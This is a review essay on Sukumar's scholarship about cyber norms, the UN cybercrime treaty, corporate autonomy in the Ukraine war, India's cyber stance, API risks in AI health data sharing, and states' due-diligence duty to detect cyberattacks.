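There is strong evidence that Russia and China made these proposals, but their aims are less certain. States often ask for things they expect to trade away, and the informal meetings where they make such trades left no public record. China dropped several of its proposals, including the one on critical information systems, after the chair removed them, while Russia tried to restore its own. Sukumar and Basu attribute the difference to China's larger stake in the digital economy and its preference for some treaty over none. Song and Pehamberger (2026) also find that the two countries' cooperation in cyberspace is more complicated than their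 talk of a "no limits" partnership implies.

Sukumar and Basu write that the proposals would criminalize only the conduct of states, so Russia and China could go on using private hackers and deny involvement. This explanation fits the article's own evidence poorly, because the Russian proposal on critical systems would have applied to anyone who created the software, and to companies that ignored government security guidelines. Moscow may not have expected anyone to enforce the rules against hackers it shelters. Just Security describes a system in which the Russian regime protects criminal groups that serve it, while others may face prosecution.

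Few countries openly supported the proposals. In September 2023, only Egypt, Iran and Venezuela backed the full list of additional crimes, and only Tanzania, Morocco and Egypt joined Russia in opposing the safeguards on legal assistance. The EU and more than 20 countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines, defended those safeguards.

The negotiating states agreed on a final text in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it that December. CSEP's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), which summarises a closed-door seminar in Delhi on the Chinese and Russian proposals, notes that the treaty is the first legally binding UN instrument on cybercrime. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. At the end of that month it still had fewer signatories than the Budapest Convention, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington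 think tank that wants the United States to press its allies not to ratify.

Russian diplomacy succeeded in getting a treaty, but the treaty is far from the order that Sukumar and Basu think Russia wanted. The September 2023 draft had already left out the offence of interfering with critical information systems and many of the extra crimes. Human rights groups still say that the final text has weak safeguards and gives governments wide surveillance powers. That may partly reflect Russian and Chinese pressure, but it may also reflect what police forces in many other countries wanted. Studying two countries' proposals is not enough to distinguish these influences.

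### Companies with their own foreign policies

Rules between governments have limited effect if private companies run the networks. In *Digital corporate autonomy* (2025), Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues criticize theories of economic rivalry that treat companies as tools of their home governments. They argue that large technology companies can make their own choices in a conflict, because states depend on their infrastructure and because so much diplomacy now happens informally. The article's two case studies are the war in Ukraine and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which has had to deal with an informal agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales to China.

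Microsoft moved Ukrainian government data to servers elsewhere in Europe free of charge, a service worth about $540 million. Amazon carried data out of Ukraine on portable storage devices. Several companies also restricted their business in Russia more than sanctions required. Many of these arrangements began with an informal meeting or, in the case of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, a minister's appeal on Twitter.

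Starlink is the best evidence for the argument. Ukrainian forces depended on it for communications, but it did not work beyond the front lines when they tried to retake territory in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused to enable it near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. According to Broeders and colleagues, SpaceX used this dependence to get the US government to agree to pay $145 million for Ukraine's use of the service.

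The other examples are less convincing, since Microsoft and Amazon did roughly what the US government would have wanted. The authors define autonomy as the ability to choose and count complying with a government as a choice, which makes the idea hard to refute. It is most useful where a company and its government want different things, as they did over Starlink.

The case also raises a legal problem for the companies, because Russia may regard them as participants in the war, and therefore as lawful targets, if they help defend military networks. Sukumar had wanted the 2017 UN GGE to limit the role of private actors in cyberattacks, but a norm about attacks would not cover a company that withdraws a service an army depends on. In "Core concerns" (2024), he and Broeders argue for a governance framework to protect the internet's global infrastructure.

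### India's position

Sukumar and colleagues class India as a "swing state", along with countries such as Brazil and South Africa. It belongs to neither the Western group nor the one led by Russia and China, so both court it. Swing states can play the two sides off against each other, but if they are too inconsistent, they may lose credibility and find it harder to form alliances. The title of Sukumar's 2021 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security*, "Look West or Look East? India at the Crossroads of Cyberspace", suggests that India will have to choose a side. According to the 2024 article, however, there is not always a reason to choose.

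Devanny and Laudrain (2025) largely agree in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They write that India does not yet have to choose between the camps and does not want to. It has supported the UN GGE, the Open-Ended Working Group and the cybercrime negotiations in turn. The public record of the cybercrime talks is consistent with this, since Sukumar and Basu do not list India among either the supporters or the opponents of the Russian and Chinese proposals of September 2023.

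Sukumar usually begins his explanation of India's stance with its place among the great powers, while Devanny and Laudrain begin with the government in Delhi, where the agencies that conduct cyber operations answer to the prime minister and have more influence than the diplomats who negotiate norms. They suggest that India holds back partly because it wants to keep its own operations unconstrained. For example, it has stayed out of Western-led efforts to regulate commercial spyware while an Indian spyware industry has grown. They also cite Basu's view that nobody in India has clearly said what the country wants from the global talks, apart from help with its own cybersecurity.

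India's official cyber delegations rarely include people from outside government, according to the Carnegie study, so Sukumar's place in the Tallinn Manual consultations was unusual. The rarity of outsiders also casts some doubt on how committed India is to the multistakeholder position he defended in 2015, since a government that believed in that model would probably bring more of them to its own negotiations.

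Sukumar's 2017 point about self-defence may also be out of date. He assumed that India would want the right to answer a cyber operation with conventional force because he was thinking of Pakistan, whose military is weaker. Devanny and Laudrain find that Indian strategists now worry more about China, which is stronger than India. By Sukumar's logic, an explicit right of self-defence deters weaker opponents, so it would do little to protect India from China and could give China a justification for using force.

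## AI in public services and the duty to detect attacks

Sukumar's two papers on AI are both about cyberattacks. One is about governments opening national health data to AI developers, which could expose the data, and the patients who rely on the resulting services, to hostile states. In the other, Sukumar argues that governments will have greater duties under international law once software lets them automatically detect attacks leaving their networks. He seems to have finished both papers by mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the AI in them is mostly software trained for one job, such as making a diagnosis or spotting odd network traffic.

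### The middleware dilemma

In *The middleware dilemma of middle powers* (2023), Sukumar starts with countries that have too few doctors, teachers and lawyers and can't afford to train enough of them. He focuses mainly on middle powers, which are important in their region and have some influence over global rules but lack a great power's resources. AI services look like a way around the shortage, and these governments have data on their entire populations, which AI developers want.

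Sukumar expects many governments to share data through their digital public infrastructure rather than simply publish their datasets. This infrastructure consists of state-backed systems, such as identity or payment systems, on which others can build services. It includes what he calls middleware, the public layer of standards and APIs that connects national data to outside services. An API, or application programming interface, is the code through which one program requests data or services from another. Middleware lets a government decide which data a company gets, for how long and for what purpose, and withdraw permission later. The government can also require the company to offer an affordable service in return.

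But every API is also a possible way in for an attacker. Sukumar gives several reasons why APIs tend to be badly defended. Administrators can't see inside the external applications that constantly query their databases. "Zombie" APIs may keep leaking data long after their developers have abandoned them. Designers often collect more data than they need, which makes each breach worse, and it is rarely clear who is responsible for repairing the damage. A government must therefore either forgo AI services it badly needs or put both those services and its databases at risk.

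He describes three ways of giving developers access to data. With an ordinary API, a company retrieves the data, anonymizes it and trains its own model. The government then has to trust the company to anonymize the data properly, and many developing countries lack regulators or courts that could deal with a failure.

Under the "clean room" approach, the company trains its model in a closed environment that the data never leaves. This depends on secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without revealing their data to one another. It looks like the safest option for privacy, but it would not protect against records that an attacker had already falsified, because a model learns the same errors wherever it is trained.

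The last option is to connect public data to the machine-learning APIs that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell. A start-up can use these to rent a ready-made model or to train its own on the cloud company's computers. Sukumar thought this might be popular, since few start-ups can train models by themselves. But it makes the government dependent on a cloud company that, as he points out, bears little of the loss when an attack hits its customers. The models and data also need frequent updates, and an attacker could disguise an intrusion as an update.

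### How developers misuse machine-learning APIs

Sukumar's main evidence that developers don't understand these tools is *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, a study by Wan, Liu and colleagues. They examined 360 open-source applications, as they stood in August 2020, that used Google's or Amazon's machine-learning APIs. When they suspected a mistake, they ran the application and compared its use of the API with a better one. They found misuses in 69% of the applications.

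Sukumar writes that developers "routinely" called the wrong API, giving the example of confusing image classification with object detection. One application in the study was supposed to list the contents of a fridge from a photo, but it used classification, which labels the picture as a whole, so it was bound to miss most of the food. But Wan and colleagues found this confusion in only 5 of the 57 applications that used either tool. Other mistakes were much more common. Of the 62 applications that used Google's tool for judging the emotion in a text, 24 misread its output. Across the whole study, 206 of the 360 applications never checked whether their input was in a form the API could accept.

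The study measured accuracy, speed and cost, and did not look for security holes. It therefore supports Sukumar's claim that developers misunderstand machine-learning APIs, but not his claim that this makes them "ripe for exploitation". The missing input checks are the closest evidence for that second claim, since someone could presumably crash an application without them on purpose. *A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) lists 20 kinds of misuse and finds them still common in open-source projects and industry.

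### Brazil, Singapore and India

Sukumar compares three health systems that came to rely on APIs during the COVID-19 pandemic. Brazil has had a universal health service since 1988 and specialized national databases since 1993, but it struggled to link them. Patients had no unique identity number, and private organizations wrote their own software to match patient records, some of them not anonymized. In 2020 the government was about to pilot a national health data network in one state, but it launched the network nationwide instead and required every laboratory to submit its COVID-19 test results.

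Sukumar expects AI development in Brazil to be decentralized, with towns and local health providers giving researchers and companies access through their own APIs. A small municipality probably won't test its code as thoroughly as a national agency would, and one weak local API could let an attacker into national databases.

Singapore had been more cautious about health data, perhaps because hackers stole the personal information of 1.5 million patients from its SingHealth system in 2018. But by early 2022 its open-data portal offered more than 100 health datasets, including 40 that the government added two weeks after publishing guidelines on AI in healthcare. The detailed guidelines tell developers to watch for maliciously introduced data and to have a plan for shutting the AI down and returning to manual procedures. They are not binding, however, and Sukumar worries that poorer countries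 will copy the open portal without a regulator as capable as Singapore's.

He may overstate the danger from the portal itself. Many of the datasets he mentions are population statistics, such as cancer incidence or the number of hospital facilities, which reveal little about individual patients and would be of limited use for training a diagnostic tool. He notes, though, that most of them were static and that the risk would grow if Singapore began supplying live health data.

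India planned the tightest central control. Its National Health Stack was to have three layers: data, including health IDs and patients' long-term records; APIs governing access and consent; and apps for the public. Progress was slow because state governments, which are responsible for health, were wary of a national scheme, and big private hospital groups did not want to standardize their records. The central government tried to use its contact-tracing and vaccination apps to regain momentum.

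In India's case, Sukumar worries more about the government than the market. He argues that if officials decide how to label the data and who may see it, without outside oversight, researchers will find it hard to investigate a breach. He adds that Indian officials have a record of not responding to serious security incidents. He discloses that he volunteers for iSPIRT, a Bengaluru non-profit that developed some of India's API-based infrastructure, but has no part in its health work. The connection does not seem to have softened his criticism.

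Ashoka University's *Ashoka at AI Impact Summit 2026* reports that India's health minister launched a national strategy for AI in healthcare on 17 February 2026, along with a platform for benchmarking health AI. The strategy covers data stewardship and clinical validation, both of which bear on Sukumar's concerns. Good benchmarks could reveal that a model performs badly, unless someone has tampered with the test data too.

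### From the API to the patient

The threats Sukumar lists could combine in a single attack, though he does not trace one from start to finish. Suppose an attacker gets into a health database through a local API with weak authentication and quietly changes some of the records. An AI developer then retrieves those records to update a diagnostic model. The model learns a false pattern, and it may still pass its tests if the developer draws the test cases from the same records. When a patient describes her symptoms to a health bot that uses the model, the bot tells her she doesn't need a doctor, and nobody reviews its advice.

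An attacker could also make the service unavailable, which would do the most harm in places that relied on it instead of hiring staff. Sukumar thinks either kind of attack could kill people and destroy public trust in AI services.

The incidents he cites support only the first part of this scenario. They include the SingHealth theft, a 2021 report that Chinese hackers had targeted the Aadhaar database, and an attack that year targeting vaccination data at Brazil's health ministry. These show that hackers want health and identity data, but none involved a corrupted AI model or a patient who received bad advice from one. The later steps also depend on his assumption that AI services will run with very little human supervision. A doctor who reads the model's suggestion before acting on it might well notice that something is wrong.

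He expects middle powers to seek help from countries with stronger cyber defences, as India, Japan and Australia have done with the United States through the Quad, or to promote norms on the security of AI services. Both responses are sensible, but they would do little about a badly written API in a small town. A government would need to spend money on inspectors and engineers to deal with that, and he says less about this.

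### Software that detects attacks

Sukumar presented his other AI paper, *‘Responsibility to detect?’* (2022), at the annual conference of NATO's cyber defence centre. He first explains why organizations often fail to notice attacks. Older detection software was designed for networks that rarely changed, and it looks for the signatures of known threats or for unusual entries in security logs. Today a company may store its data with one cloud provider, route its traffic through another and depend on many outside APIs, so nobody sees the whole network.

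Autonomous threat detection software finds, and sometimes responds to, malicious network activity with little or no human supervision. Sukumar's example is ASTRID, an EU-backed pilot project. According to the University of Surrey's *ASTRID*, the project ran from 2018 to 2021 and aimed to detect sophisticated attacks on cloud-based services and trigger an automated response.

As Sukumar describes it, ASTRID has three parts. The first collects logs, events and traffic measurements from across the network, using small APIs attached to each component. The second uses machine-learning algorithms to compare this data with normal behaviour and look for anomalies. If one part of the network looks suspicious, the system gathers more data from it. The third warns human administrators in real time and suggests a response. Sukumar says the design also needs common technical standards to read security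 information from different companies' products, and he points to an effort by internet engineers to write them.

He suggests that a government could require every network operator in the country to install such software. Alternatively, it could connect its national incident-response team to the systems that private companies already run, so that the team receives their alerts automatically.

This goes well beyond ASTRID, which monitors services whose operators have agreed to attach its sensors. A country contains thousands of networks, and the owners of the home routers and neglected servers that attackers like to hijack may be the least likely to install sensors. Sukumar acknowledges other weaknesses. Attackers could corrupt the data from which the algorithms learn, and the system relies on APIs, which have the security problems he describes in his chapter on health services. Repressive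 governments could also use the system as an excuse to inspect private communications.

### From being able to detect to having to

The legal argument is based on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice stated the principle in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held that a state must not "knowingly" allow such use of its territory. Due diligence requires a proper effort, so a state that fails to prevent the harm has not necessarily broken the law.

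Sukumar cites the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which wrote in 2001 that due diligence requires states to keep up with technological change. The standard for reasonable effort can therefore rise. He argues that if software can detect attacks early and at an acceptable cost, a reasonable state will use it, and its duty will expand from stopping attacks under way to monitoring for and preventing them.

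The argument works only if due diligence is binding in cyberspace, and states disagreed about that when he wrote. The Netherlands said a binding rule existed, while Singapore wanted more clarity about the "degree of knowledge" it would require. Many of the lawyers who accept a rule think it obliges states only to stop attacks, not to prevent or even monitor for them. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias, whom Sukumar cites, argue that existing law gives states a patchwork of protective duties, whether or not there is a single rule for cyberspace.

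Sukumar finds signs of an emerging rule in the UN talks. Under the UN GGE's 2021 report, states are expected to take feasible steps to detect, investigate and address wrongful acts from their territory once they are aware of them. Negotiators in a parallel UN group had also rejected wording that would have limited this expectation to hackers acting for a state. But the norm is voluntary, and rejecting a narrow version of it does not mean the negotiators accepted a broad legal duty. The 2021 report also states that countries are not expected to monitor all activity on their networks. This counts against Sukumar's reading, and he does not discuss it.

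The 2001 text is also a weaker basis than he implies. It was written for hazardous activities with physical consequences across a border, such as pollution from a factory. One can extend it to hacking by analogy, but states would have to accept this.

### What a state has to know

Even if the duty exists, it depends on what a state knows. Lawyers distinguish between actual knowledge, such as credible information that an attack is under way, and constructive knowledge, which means the state should have known. Sukumar thinks both fit cyberattacks poorly. Hackers take over computers well before they use them, and at that stage their target and motives are still unclear. By the time a state has actual knowledge, it may be unable to stop the attack without disrupting its own services. Constructive knowledge is hard to prove, and the lawyer François Delerue considers the standard of proof "very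 high".

Sukumar believes automated detection would narrow this gap by warning states earlier and sometimes indicating the target. It could also help with attacks that only pass through a country, which are especially hard to notice because routers choose the path automatically.

This is the most persuasive part of his argument, because a government that has received a specific warning can't easily claim ignorance. But an alert about odd traffic is only a suspicion, and a national system would produce many false alerts. If each alert counted as knowledge, governments would have to act on more of them than they could handle, and some might prefer not to install the software. A court could respond that a state which avoids widely available tools "should have known", but that would solve the problem only once the tools were so common that refusing them looked unreasonable.

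### Whether poorer states owe the same

Sukumar accepts that cost or export controls may prevent developing countries from obtaining detection software, and he predicts that due diligence will develop unevenly as a result. He does not say whether these countries would have a lighter duty in the meantime. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary partly answers this by treating a state's economic level as one factor in judging its efforts, but not as a reason to excuse it from the duty altogether. Under the 2021 UN norm, states are likewise expected to take only steps that are reasonably available and feasible.

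A duty that varies with capacity seems fair to poorer states, but it would be weakest where attackers are most likely to go, because they can route their operations through whichever country watches its networks least. Wealthier states could reduce this problem by paying for detection elsewhere. Otherwise, Sukumar's higher standard would mostly bind countries that already have good defences.

### What has changed since 2022

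AI has changed more than the law has. The strongest models can now find flaws in software and break into networks with little human help, so an attacker no longer needs a large skilled team to probe every local health system. This makes Sukumar's warning about neglected APIs more urgent. In *Securing Cyberspace for Peace*, a review for the UN's disarmament research institute, Mraz (2026) describes the threats to international security in cyberspace as escalating.

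Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. If "reasonable steps" do expand with technology, they may come to include such repairs as well as the monitoring Sukumar had in mind. Fast attacks are a problem for his approach, because an early warning is less useful if the attack is over before officials have read it. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop about a related question, whether AI changes how the law applies to military cyber operations.

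Sukumar also paid little attention to who would supply the AI. The strongest models come from American companies and the best freely downloadable ones from China, so most middle powers depend on foreign suppliers for the model as well as the cloud. In October 2026 Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, warned that this dependence could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026). Raghavan has a commercial interest, since Sarvam builds Indian models, but the risk is real because a government could secure every API in its health system and still lose the service if a foreign supplier withdrew the model.

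Sukumar does not seem to have revisited either paper in light of these changes. Ashoka University's list of his publications includes no later work mainly about AI. The Institute for Competitiveness, an Indian think tank, announced an online conversation with him in April 2024, but there is no public record of what he said. Ashoka's account of its part in the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, names several of its academics but not him, though he may have attended. He has made no known public statements on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on catastrophic risks from AI.
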